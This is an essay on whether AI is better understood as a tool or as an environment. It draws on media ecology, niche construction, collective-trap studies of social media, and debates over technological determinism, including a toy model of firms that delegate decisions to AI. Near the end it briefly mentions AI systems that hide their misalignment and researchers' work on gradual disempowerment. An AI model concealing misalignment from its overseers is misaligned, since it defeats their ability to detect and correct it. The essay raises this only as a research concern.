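A reader who works on financial markets commented on Sacasas's essay that transforming how people choose and think may be the whole point of AI, because it lets them do what had seemed impossible. A change in judgment can be an improvement, as when someone learns statistics. Sacasas therefore needs evidence that AI makes judgment worse, as well as evidence that it changes judgment.

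### Could anything prove it wrong?

If people can't see the environment they live in, a media ecologist can dismiss any study that finds no effect. McLuhan came close to this in his criticism of Wilbur Schramm's research on children and television. Schramm had found places that television had not reached and run tests there. McLuhan objected that Schramm had measured viewing time, vocabulary and taste in programmes without first studying the television image, and so "had nothing to report". He said the same methods would have missed the effects of the printed book in 1500. McLuhan may have been right that Schramm measured the wrong things, but he didn't name a measurement that would have settled the matter.

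McLuhan's forecasts could also be slippery. According to Playboy, General Motors paid him handsomely to say that automobiles were a thing of the past. When Oltmans brought up the "obsolete" motorcar a few years later, McLuhan explained that the jet had put a new environment around the car, and that an old service can continue beside a new one. Continued car use could not prove him wrong under that definition of "obsolete".

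In his defence, McLuhan called his ideas probes and told Playboy he would junk any that events did not bear out. In *Laws of Media* (1988), excerpted in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he and his son Eric wrote that studying ground on its own terms is "virtually impossible". But McLuhan had suggested an indirect method in a 1967 essay, where he wrote that people learn what a new environment is by perceiving its consequences for the old one.

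A claim about a particular environment can be tested if whoever makes it says in advance what should change and for whom. On Freelancer.com, for example, the claim about non-users would have failed if tailoring had kept predicting callbacks just as well for letters written without the platform's tool. On its own, "AI is an environment" is closer to an instruction about where to look.

### Is AI special?

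McLuhan counted every technology as a medium. He told Playboy that people's relationship to the computer was similar in nature to prehistoric people's relationship to a boat or a wheel, though he thought electric technology was more inclusive than earlier technologies. Sacasas says that digital media as a whole are an environment. If so, calling AI an environment is no reason to fear it more than other technologies, such as street lighting.

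This objection seems correct, but it weakens the case only somewhat. "Pollutant" also covers many substances, and a regulator who knows that something is a pollutant still has to ask how much of it there is and whom it reaches. The word is useful because it prompts those questions. However, anyone who thinks AI is a particularly dangerous environment has to identify something about it that railways and electric light lack.

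One possible difference follows from Charley Johnson's example. People can ask a chatbot whether they rely on it too much and get a reasonable-sounding answer, which they can't do with a light bulb. Newspapers and teachers also influence how people judge them, so this is a difference of degree. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, fits its reply to the person asking.

### Who built it, and for whom?

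The Welsh critic Raymond Williams made the best-known political objection to McLuhan in *Television* (1974). Williams argued that if a medium has the same effects whoever controls it and whatever they broadcast, there is no point in debating who should control it. Yet people had developed broadcasting with purposes in mind, and governments and companies had used it in different ways. Britain gave it to a public corporation while the United States left it largely to commercial networks, and viewers in the two countries got noticeably different television.

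One of McLuhan's own examples supports Williams. McLuhan retells the economist Robert Theobald's story about missionaries who brought steel axes to Aboriginal Australians. Stone axes had been scarce and had been a sign of men's importance. The missionaries gave plenty of steel axes to women and children, and the men had to borrow them and lost their standing. McLuhan attributes this to a new technology meeting a traditional society. But the missionaries decided who got the axes, and if they had given them only to the men, the result might have been quite different.

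Williams's objection has less force against Postman, who insists on asking who gains power from a new technology and who loses it. In his 1998 talk he blamed businessmen for what television had done to American politics, though he said they had meant only to make money, not to turn politics into entertainment. That seems a fair reply to Williams. Intentions explain why people build and sell a technology, but they explain much less of its effects, many of which nobody wanted. Power still matters, because someone has to be able to change the arrangement. Freelancer.com, for example, decided which members got the letter-writing button, and it sets the limit on bids.

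The historian Leo Marx worried about the word "technology" itself. In a 2010 article that Sacasas quotes at length, Marx argues that people have come to treat technology as an "all-purpose agent of change" with a will of its own. This habit spares citizens from making decisions and leaves them feeling politically powerless. Sacasas agrees that the word obscures responsibility, though he attributes more influence to material things than Marx does.

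"Environment" may be even worse in this respect, because it makes people think of weather. If a company's screening system rejects good applicants, blaming the hiring environment excuses the company at least as well as saying "the algorithm decided". Postman warned that media tend to become "mythic", meaning that people start to treat them as part of nature. He said the average American would find the idea of broadcasting television only from five to eleven in the evening as ridiculous as asking the sun to rise at ten.

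People build most of the environments they live in, and those people can be identified. A city shapes its residents' days whether they like it or not, but residents can name its planners, landlords and council, and can sometimes vote the council out. Someone who calls AI an environment can likewise name the laboratory that trained the model, the firm that bought it and the agency that allowed the purchase.

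### A narrower claim

A claim about combined effects survives these objections. When many people use AI, their separate uses can together change the conditions in which everyone chooses, including people who don't use AI, sometimes without anyone intending the change. The hiring studies support this claim for one part of the labour market. It is compatible with Postman's distinction between a machine and a medium, and with the tool framing's rule that some person or company must answer for what a system does.

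The hiring studies contradict McLuhan's further claim that content and use hardly matter, since editing a machine-written letter was associated with more offers and a plain instruction made résumé screeners less biased. McLuhan didn't hold to the claim consistently either. In *Understanding Media* he ridiculed David Sarnoff, the head of RCA, the broadcasting company, for saying that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. Five years later he told *Playboy* that environmental changes are "morally neutral" and that how people perceive and react to them will decide the consequences, which is largely compatible with Sarnoff's view.

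Sacasas's claim about judgment may still turn out to be true, but the narrower claim doesn't depend on it. People whose judgment is as good as ever can still end up in a hiring market that none of them would have chosen. This also affects how researchers should look for the harm. They usually study a tool by comparing people who use it with people who don't. If AI has made things worse for both groups, that comparison will understate the harm and could miss it entirely.

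## How to tell whether a technology has become an environment

Researchers need some idea of when to look for harm among people who don't use a technology. The term "environment" is too vague to be enough on its own, because almost every technology changes its surroundings a little.

*On the Meaning of the Web as an Object of Study* (Gutierrez and Hernández, 2026) sorts technologies into tools, machines and environments. A tool, such as a hammer, extends what a person can do and leaves that person in full control. A machine, such as a washing machine or a car, takes over part of the work. An environment, such as a city or a traffic system, determines which actions are possible but doesn't do a job for anyone. It seems right to put the car and the traffic system in different categories, but the classification doesn't explain how to recognise the change from machine to environment.

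Four criteria make that easier to check:

1. The technology affects people who don't use it.
2. Its exit cost, meaning what a person or organisation loses by giving it up while others keep it, rises as more people adopt it.
3. It changes the abilities, norms or options with which people choose.
4. Its important effects appear only in the aggregate, when many people use it.

These are working criteria for comparing the two framings, not an established test. Each comes in degrees, and there is no pass mark.

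Researchers can check for effects on non-users, as Cui and colleagues did on Freelancer.com. To study what people lose by opting out, they can ask how much people would pay for a technology while varying how many others have it. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that parents would pay over 60% more for a teenager's AI subscription when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Researchers can also look for changes in ability by testing how people work without the technology, and for changes in options by checking which alternatives remain, such as whether the bus still runs.

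Aggregate effects are harder to study because even a careful trial with a hundred users can miss them. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical example. AI systems can become less accurate and less varied when developers train them on the output of earlier systems. Each person may gain in the short term by handing a task to AI, but if enough people do it, their AI-made work ends up in training data and future systems get worse for everyone.

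### Six cases

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Affects non-users | Exit cost rises with adoption | Changes abilities, norms or options | Effects appear only in aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hammer at home | Barely | No | Slightly | No |
| Electric light | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Partly |
| A car in a city built for cars | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Mostly |
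| Money | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Mostly |
| One person's offline chatbot | Barely | No | Possibly, for its owner | No |
| An AI screen used by most employers | Strongly | Probably, for employers | Yes | Mostly |

The hammer gets low ratings partly because the example is a household hammer. Its owner would lose the same thing by throwing it out whether or not the neighbours had hammers, but a builder who gives up a nail gun may lose contracts to builders who kept theirs. Competition makes almost any labour-saving tool harder to give up as rivals adopt it, so this growing difficulty is weak evidence that a technology has become an environment when none of the other criteria apply.

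Electric light is a mixed case. A lamp helps its owner read at night whether or not anyone else has one, but a city's shops and factories need many lamps to stay open after dark. When they do stay open, even someone who prefers candles at home may end up working a night shift.

More cars on the road can make driving easier to give up, because congestion makes it less attractive. But they can also make it harder to give up, because shops move to places where drivers can park, and bus routes lose passengers and close. In a city built for cars, the loss of nearby shops and buses usually matters more than the congestion, so even people who hate driving buy a car.

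Money meets the criteria about as fully as anything does. A person who refuses to use it still lives among prices and will struggle to rent a room, and no single shopper causes inflation. Yet few people want to abolish it. A technology can be an environment and still be very beneficial, so whether it does harm is a separate question.

The offline chatbot runs on one person's laptop. It might alter its owner's judgment, as Sacasas fears, but it hardly affects anyone else as long as few people have one. If most job applicants used such a program to write their letters to employers, tailored letters would lose their value, as they did on Freelancer.com, even if every copy of the program stayed offline. Inspecting the software wouldn't reveal this, because the software would be the same in both cases.

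### A tool for the recruiter, an environment for the applicant

A recruiter who uses AI to screen applications can adjust its settings, overrule it and perhaps cancel the contract, but an applicant can't do any of this. If most employers use AI screening, she can't avoid it by applying elsewhere, and if they use the same system, it may repeat its mistakes about her at each one. She may start writing her applications to suit the software, for instance by repeating phrases from the job advertisement.

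By Postman's distinction, the screen is both a machine and part of an environment, but to different degrees for different people, so it makes little sense to ask which it is without saying for whom. This also matters for the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because the employer can audit the system or limit what it does, but the applicant has to rely on the employer to do so.

### Infrastructure, institutions and other near neighbours

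Infrastructure is a shared system that other activities depend on, such as a power grid. People notice it mostly when it fails. An environment can have its largest effects while everything works. Tailored letters lost their value because the letter-writing button worked, even though hiring did not depend on the button. Many technologies are both infrastructure and environments. Gutierrez and Hernández compare the Web to electricity, which stopped fascinating people once it had become basic infrastructure.

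Narayanan and Kapoor classify AI as a "general-purpose technology", meaning one with many uses across the economy. The number of uses a technology has doesn't determine how much it affects people who don't use it. TikTok has a fairly narrow use but can change social life on a campus for students who have never opened it. A technology could also have hundreds of uses and matter little to anyone except its users.

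An institution is a set of rules and roles that lasts because people follow it and expect others to. Courts and money are both institutions. People can, at least in principle, reform an institution by changing its rules. The ease of producing a tailored letter isn't a rule, so no vote will reverse it, although employers could change what they ask applicants to send.

An agent pursues goals, but an environment can affect people without having any, as when traffic makes them late. The two categories can overlap. If thousands of AI agents bid in a market, each might count as an agent, but a person trading there would face their combined bids as market conditions.

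*From "Tool" to "Niche Partner"* proposes "niche partner" and "environment engineer" as metaphors for AI, and it ties AI's influence to the companies and states that deploy it. Even so, "niche" is a more useful word than "engineer", which fits the screening system awkwardly because employers and applicants make most of the changes to the hiring market.

### Niche construction

In biology, niche construction is the process by which organisms modify their own and one another's niches, meaning the selection pressures that populations face. When beavers build a dam, they create a pond, which affects which beavers survive and breed. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, note that the dam changes selection on many traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. The dam may also outlast its builders, so later beavers inherit a pond along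 with their genes. Biologists call this ecological inheritance. A termite mound, for example, grows with its colony but may affect the surrounding land for millennia, according to *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026).

Dairy farming is the best-studied human example. It added milk to adult diets, which favoured people whose genes let them digest milk sugar after childhood, and those gene variants spread.

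Laland and colleagues give three conditions for checking a claim of this kind, simplified from earlier work:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences selection pressures on some organism, which may be a different one.
3. At least one affected population evolves in response.

Meeting the first two is enough for niche construction. The third shows that it has actually caused evolution.

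Calling a technology an environment doesn't by itself specify who changed the surroundings, what now succeeds in them or who has changed as a result. On Freelancer.com, workers who used the button changed the supply of letters, and employers then gave less weight to tailoring and more to reputation scores. That roughly meets the first two conditions, with getting hired in place of survival. The third would require evidence that workers changed in response, perhaps by taking badly paid jobs to build up their ratings.

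In competitive selection, firms or states that adopt an advantageous practice grow at the expense of those that don't. Niche construction also complicates this process, because adoption changes which practices are advantageous. For instance, automated job applications made automated screening worth more to employers.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a similar feedback in consumer technology, where a successful platform's apps, accessories and user base form a niche that locks users in. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how influence can also run both ways, with algorithms affecting which cultural traits spread and people selecting among the algorithms.

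*Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* distinguishes the effects surroundings can have on how an organism develops from their effects on how well it competes. This distinction is also useful for AI. A hiring market can favour some applicants without changing what any of them can do, whereas a student who learns to write with a chatbot may develop different abilities even if they compete with nobody. Sacasas's worry resembles the student's case, so the hiring studies have little bearing on it.

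Biologists disagree about how much the theory adds. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) presents a debate between one advocate and four sceptics, who all accept that niche construction happens. The sceptics think natural selection produces the evolutionary change, and that dairy farming altered selection much as a change in climate might. The advocate replies that climate varies independently of the organisms, whereas a constructed environment depends on what they do, often over many generations. That dependence is the main reason to apply the idea to AI, which we can do without settling whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right.

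The sceptics also complain that the definition is so broad that it includes the warm, moist air around a mammal's body. Laland and colleagues accept that everything an organism does changes its environment to some degree, so researchers must judge which changes are large enough to matter. The four criteria for technologies have the same weakness.

Even its advocate accepts that niche construction can help organisms in the short term and harm them as its effects build up. When that happens, people can sometimes agree to stop, unlike beavers building dams, so it is worth finding out whether they would want to.

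### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether social media is a product market trap, which they defined as a situation in which people choose to use a product although they would be better off if nobody used it. The *American Economic Review* published their study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in 2025.

The researchers recruited US college students online between July and September 2023. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. The average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women.

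Users first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The researchers told them that a computer would draw an offer for one randomly chosen student at each university, who would receive it only if it exceeded the price she had named. A student could therefore miss a deal she wanted by naming too high a price, or commit herself to a bad one by naming too low a price. On average, users asked for $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

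The researchers then asked users to imagine that all other participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. The average price fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Users therefore wanted more money to leave when others stayed, which meets the exit-cost criterion.

Finally, students chose whether to deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including their own. The others would receive just enough money to make up for it. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for the deactivation and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something. The Instagram result is less clear than its average suggests, since the median user would have wanted $10 in compensation. Non-users would pay more than users to have everyone else leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram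 figure comes from only 25 people.

The gap between the two kinds of answer measures how much worse off a student is as a non-user among TikTok users than in a world without TikTok. Let $U$ be her well-being as a user and $N$ her well-being as a non-user while others stay, with a world without TikTok set at zero. Her price for leaving alone is $U - N$, or $55 on average. Her value for TikTok's existence is $U$, or minus $24, so $N$ is minus $79. A standard study would measure only the $55, which would suggest that TikTok makes its users better off. The $65 that actual non-users would pay is an estimate of roughly the same loss from different people, and it is reassuringly close to $79.

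When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they stayed, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok answers also mentioned addiction. Companies can also make staying away harder. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of TikTok hiding comments from people without an account.

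The researchers ran the same test with map apps to see whether students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone use. Map users still placed a positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% preferred a world without them. That value fell when the choice covered everyone, so this kind of dislike may have affected the social media figures too. But nearly everyone in the sample used maps, which suggests that popularity alone doesn't create a trap.

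The dollar figures call for some caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Participants were deciding whether to leave for four weeks, not permanently. The mass deactivation never happened because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45% on average. The researchers concede that their wording came close to deception.

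A collective exit can also fail even when people want one. Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 25% of teenagers were complying four months later, and that teenagers said they would need roughly two-thirds of their peers to comply first. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months after that. The ban had not made it easier for most teenagers to leave before their friends did.

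None of this shows that AI is a collective trap. A student may stay on Instagram because her friends are there, but a job applicant may use a chatbot either because it saves an evening's work or because she fears losing to applicants who use one. Social pressure can also discourage AI use. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that some people will give up their own money to punish others for using AI.

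Studies of what AI is worth to people often measure only how much money a person would want in exchange for giving it up while others keep it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, US adults surveyed in March 2026 asked for an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, though the median was $11.40. Part of that amount may reflect how useful chatbots are, and part may reflect the disadvantage of going without them while everyone else has them. To separate the two, researchers would also have to ask what people would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to give up chatbots together.

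## What determinists claim, and the mechanism behind it

Students who would pay to get rid of TikTok but keep using it may well feel that they have no choice. People often talk about AI in the same way and call its spread inevitable. Technological determinism seems to back them up, but it contains three claims that a person can accept or reject separately:

1. Technology follows its own path. Inventions arrive in an order that depends on what people already know and can make, and much less on what anyone wants.
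2. Technology shapes society.
3. People could not have chosen otherwise.

A motorway through a town changes the town, but somebody chose the route. Someone could also believe that inventions arrive in a fixed order and still think a society can refuse to use some of them.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, gives a strong recent statement of inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that people can put barriers in the stream's way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water will reach the valley floor anyway. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

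### Heilbroner, Ellul and Winner

Older determinists were often more careful. The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. Hero of Alexandria had built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. An engine that could drive a factory needed large iron cylinders cast accurately enough for a piston to fit. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble with this in the eighteenth century. Such an engine also needed specialised suppliers and a great deal of capital, which took a long time to build up.

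Heilbroner offered three other signs of a fixed order. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead, and scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance. He admitted that these signs were far from proof. They also seem better evidence of when inventions arrive than of which ones people end up using. He quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they also suggest that once the knowledge exists, people may have many devices to choose from.

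Heilbroner thought technology shapes society mainly through work. Craftsmen with hand tools could work at home and vary their hours, while a steam-driven factory needed workers present whenever the machinery was running and managers to coordinate them. Marx wrote that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thought he should have written "industrial manager" instead, because the Soviet Union called itself socialist and had much the same machines as the capitalist countries.

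Heilbroner thought people had a choice. Interchangeable parts succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions, after failing to catch on in France and England, where governments and buyers showed little interest. He called his position "soft determinism" and thought the problem was specific to one period of history, when markets spread new machines almost automatically and governments had few means of steering them. He expected technology to go on looking like an outside force until the public had far more control over it than it had in 1967.

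The French sociologist Jacques Ellul came closer to saying that people have no choice. In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* reproduces, he defined "technique" as the totality of rational and efficient methods in every field of human activity. That includes personnel management as well as engines. Each technique creates a need for others. Factories require transport networks and administrators, and machines make so much noise that people have to put money and research into producing silence.

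In *The Technological System*, Ellul argued that technique eventually becomes "a universe of means" through which people deal with nature and with one another, and that nobody stands outside it to judge it. He gave the example of speeding, which experts agreed caused many accidents. Manufacturers could have fitted engines that limited cars to 65 miles an hour. Ellul wrote that nobody seemed to have thought of this, because once engineers can build a car that does 120, the public won't accept less. He allowed that voters might be able to halt technological growth, but he thought they would never accept the economic damage.

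Ellul's example holds up only in part. France introduced general speed limits in the 1970s, and the European Union has required speed limiters on heavy lorries since the 1990s, so people inside the system could see the problem and act on it. But most private cars can still go much faster than the law allows, as Ellul would have expected.

Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), is harder to classify. One of his themes is drift, in which people adopt one technology after another without deciding where they want to go, and unintended consequences shape where they end up. Drift doesn't require technology to follow a fixed path, because people could have chosen otherwise if they had stopped to deliberate.

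Winner also described "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as adjusting human ends to match the technical means available. For instance, an employer who wants thoughtful colleagues might buy a system that scores résumés for keywords. After a few years, the employer, though still choosing freely, might think of a good applicant as someone with a high score rather than someone thoughtful.

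Political scientists often ask "Who governs?" According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner preferred to ask "What governs?", meaning whether some conditions determine how an advanced society operates no matter who holds power. Allan Dafoe has built a theory of determinism around one such condition, competition.

### Dafoe's types of determinism

Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, defended the subject in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He complained that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's work. He proposed using it for claims that put more emphasis on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society, which makes determinism a matter of degree. He reviewed the main types again in a February 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

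The easiest type to accept is "technological politics", in which technology shapes society because people built their political aims into its design. Dafoe's example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots quickly. In "technological momentum", people have a choice at first but lose much of it as they sink money and expertise into a system. For example, a city that has spread out around the car is hard to make walkable again. Dafoe therefore thinks people should look hard at big new infrastructure before they pay for it. His types also include Winner's drift.

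The remaining type concerns trends over centuries, such as faster transport and more durable materials. These trends give the most support to the claim that technology follows its own path, since it's hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal. Dafoe sees the same pattern in AI. Researchers had important ideas about training neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, long before computing was cheap enough to make good use of them. Once it was, any PhD student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found those ideas soon anyway. This is a good argument that the breakthrough was likely to come within a certain period, but it doesn't show what companies would build with it or who would have to live with the results.

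Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on the scale at which they look. Smith (1994) reports in *Does Technology Drive History?* that historians who examine where technologies come from generally conclude that they are social products. Scholars who study very long periods are more likely to conclude that technology drives events. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He imagines scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and who are told that the sea rises and falls with the moon. They would be wrong to dismiss the claim just because nobody could yet explain how the moon does it.

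The same could happen with AI in hiring. In one company, the decision to buy a résumé screener might depend on a persuasive manager, and a researcher in the meeting would see nothing inevitable about it. Across 10,000 companies over 20 years, such accidents might cancel out and leave a steady rise in screening. The researcher would be right about that company, but the overall rise would still need an explanation.

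### How competition removes options

Dafoe's explanation is "military–economic adaptationism", the theory that economic and military competition limits which social and technical arrangements survive. It works in four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and groups are free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger.
3. Other groups come under pressure to do the same, and those that refuse lose resources to the group that didn't.
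4. Over time, the arrangements that remain are mostly ones that compete well.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This process need not leave anyone better off. Dafoe mentions farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for a very long time. Competition could explain why it spread anyway, since farmland can feed more people, and a larger society can take land from a smaller one even if its own members are hungrier.

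Competition also operates at several levels. People can settle some matters by taste or custom, but a way of life that spreads will eventually need money, and it may have to survive a war. Dafoe's thesis placed the natural environment at a level above war, because a society can defeat its rivals and still exhaust the resources it lives on. This theory is a special case of a broader one he calls "sociotechnical selectionism", in which pressures besides money and force can decide what survives. He thinks the broader theory can include constructivist accounts.

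Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa regime brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went roughly 200 years without guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return in a year. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice was real but could last only until a stronger country decided to interfere.

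Still, for 200 years, generations of Japanese lived under the arrangement their rulers had chosen. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. How much choice a society has therefore depends on how strong the competition is. Competition also forced Japan to give up its old way of life but didn't determine what replaced it. Several Japanese groups fought over how to respond to the West, and restoring the emperor was only one possible answer.

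Wiblin also doubted that modern Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, designs its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks appeals to national security still influence governments. He added that people anticipate competition. A firm may adopt a technology because it expects to lose business otherwise, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws without crashing a plane.

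That makes the theory harder to test. If executives buy AI because they fear their rivals, a critic can say the cause is their belief in competition rather than competition itself. Dafoe accepts that this is a problem for researchers. One test would be to follow the firms that did not buy AI. If employers that kept human recruiters were doing just as well five years later, the others had not needed to switch. The distinction also matters for politics, because people who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism.

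### An example with two kinds of firm

Suppose that some firms delegate decisions to AI while others keep slower human review. The delegating firms start with 5% of the market and the others with 95%. If $g$ and $h$ are the yearly growth rates of the two groups, the ratio of their market shares after $t$ years is

$$\frac{5}{95}\times\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)^t$$

The delegating firms reach half the market when this ratio equals 1. That takes about 63 years if they grow by 10% a year and the others by 5%, or about 22 years if they grow by 20% and the others still grow by 5%. These growth rates are invented. The table shows the market share the delegating firms would have.

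| Year | 10% against 5% | 20% against 5% | 20% against 5%, with equal growth after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 12% | 43% | 17% |
| 30 | 18% | 74% | 17% |
| 40 | 25% | 92% | 17% |

No firm in this example changes its mind about human review, and none goes bankrupt. In the faster case, the firms with human review almost triple their sales in 22 years and still fall to half the market. Someone who interviewed their managers during that time might find many who had freely chosen human review, kept it, and were satisfied.

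The last column shows what happens if a government removes the advantage in year 10, perhaps by requiring human review of the same decisions at every firm. Both groups then grow by 5%, so the shift stops. Reversing it would require the delegating firms to grow more slowly than the others. A weaker rule that cut their growth from 20% to 12.5% from the start would move the halfway point from year 22 to about year 43. Those 21 years are enough time for several elections, and for people to find better ways of checking what AI systems decide, even if the outcome is inevitable, as Mechanize would argue.

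If the delegating firms grew faster because they offered better or cheaper services, such a rule would deprive their customers of some of that benefit. The rule also has to cover all the competitors, because foreign firms that can still delegate and sell in the same market would keep the advantage that domestic firms have lost. Military competition is even harder to regulate, since a government can't legislate for its rivals and would need an agreement that they keep.

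In real markets, firms also copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift, and an advantage may shrink as more firms have it. If mistakes and lawsuits made the delegating firms grow more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of firms that neglect safety, $g$ would be smaller than $h$ and their share would shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect delegation to be profitable, so part of the disagreement is about which growth rate is larger, and researchers could measure that.

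### Is media ecology determinist?

Marshall McLuhan is a standard example of a determinist, and the Middlebury College wiki page *Technological Determinism* presents him as one. It defines determinism as the view that technology follows a predictable path beyond cultural or political influence, and that it organises society. McLuhan fits only the second part of this definition. He thought that media shape society, but "the medium is the message" doesn't imply that media arrive in a fixed order, and he thought societies could respond to new media.

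The blogger zermatist, in *Yes, Media Ecology is Technologically Deterministic* (2026), thinks the label fits anyway and that media ecologists should stop being embarrassed by it. zermatist describes media ecology as a kind of game in which the player explains some social phenomenon as an effect of a technology that people take for granted. The player's private beliefs about free will don't matter. zermatist quotes another blogger, Clinton Ignatov, who denies that McLuhan was a determinist and says that McLuhan often used historical analogies poetically, to wake people up. zermatist accepts this as an account of McLuhan's motives but thinks his approach is determinist regardless of them.

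That seems right about the method, and it points to a weakness, since someone who always looks for a technological cause will usually find one. Heilbroner quotes Gilfillan's complaint about engineers who said that the typewriter had brought women into office work, when Japan had women office workers too, with practically no help from typewriters. A media ecologist can guard against this mistake by comparing places with and without a technology. But looking for technological causes doesn't commit anyone to inevitability, just as a doctor can study infections and still believe they can be prevented.

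Even people who follow Ellul can reject inevitability. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, apply his idea of technique as an environment to AI tools that translate sign language. They fear that institutions will treat the tools as good enough and feel less responsible for teaching and maintaining sign language. Deaf people might then have to simplify their signing to suit the software. But Seron and Fynes also propose ways for deaf people to reclaim their language, which suggests they don't see this outcome as inevitable. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure whether anyone's signing has changed.

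Cigarette smoke in a pub is literally an environment. It affects people who don't smoke, and a landlord who is the only one to ban it may lose customers to the pub next door. When Ireland banned smoking in all its pubs in 2004, landlords no longer had to worry about losing customers this way. But a ban only works if people obey it, and most Australian teenagers ignored the one on social media accounts.

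Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who introduced gradual disempowerment, takes competition very seriously but rejects Mechanize's conclusion. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now but objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that this could change. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can also influence which technologies come first. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car.

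Dafoe thinks this strategy is important but difficult. Someone usually has to find two workable paths and predict where each will lead, and a company might have soon developed the safer technology anyway. For example, safety researchers helped develop the methods that make chatbots follow instructions, but he suggests the market might have produced something similar without them, perhaps two years later. He still supports such work and would direct more of it to problems that companies have too little commercial reason to solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their misalignment.

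## What constructivists reply, and how far choice extends

Dafoe's seatbelt example is about the order in which inventions arrive. Social constructivists make the larger claim that even after an invention arrives, nothing about the device determines which version will succeed or what people will think it is for. Groups with different interests contest both, and a historian who looks only at the winning version will miss this conflict.

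### The bicycle

The standard case comes from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. Histories of the bicycle usually trace a line from the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, to the low "safety bicycle" that people still ride, and treat the odd designs in between as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker point out that people at the time saw these designs as serious rivals, and that manufacturers sold some of them. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 failed commercially, even though its fairly low front wheel and chain-driven back wheel make it look like the ancestor of the modern bicycle.

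To explain which machines survived, Pinch and Bijker start with relevant social groups, whose members share a view of what a thing is. The penny-farthing's riders were mostly young men with money and nerve, who saw it as a sporting machine. For women, according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, it was a machine that caught their skirts and threw them from a height. An advice columnist told a young lady in 1885 that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church. Pinch and Bijker also include people who never rode, such as the "anti-cyclists" who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

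They call this variety of meanings interpretive flexibility. Each group had its own problems with the bicycle and favoured designs that solved them. Racers wanted speed, while other people wanted to avoid falling off. Some solutions were social, since riding would also become easier for women if people stopped objecting to them wearing trousers.

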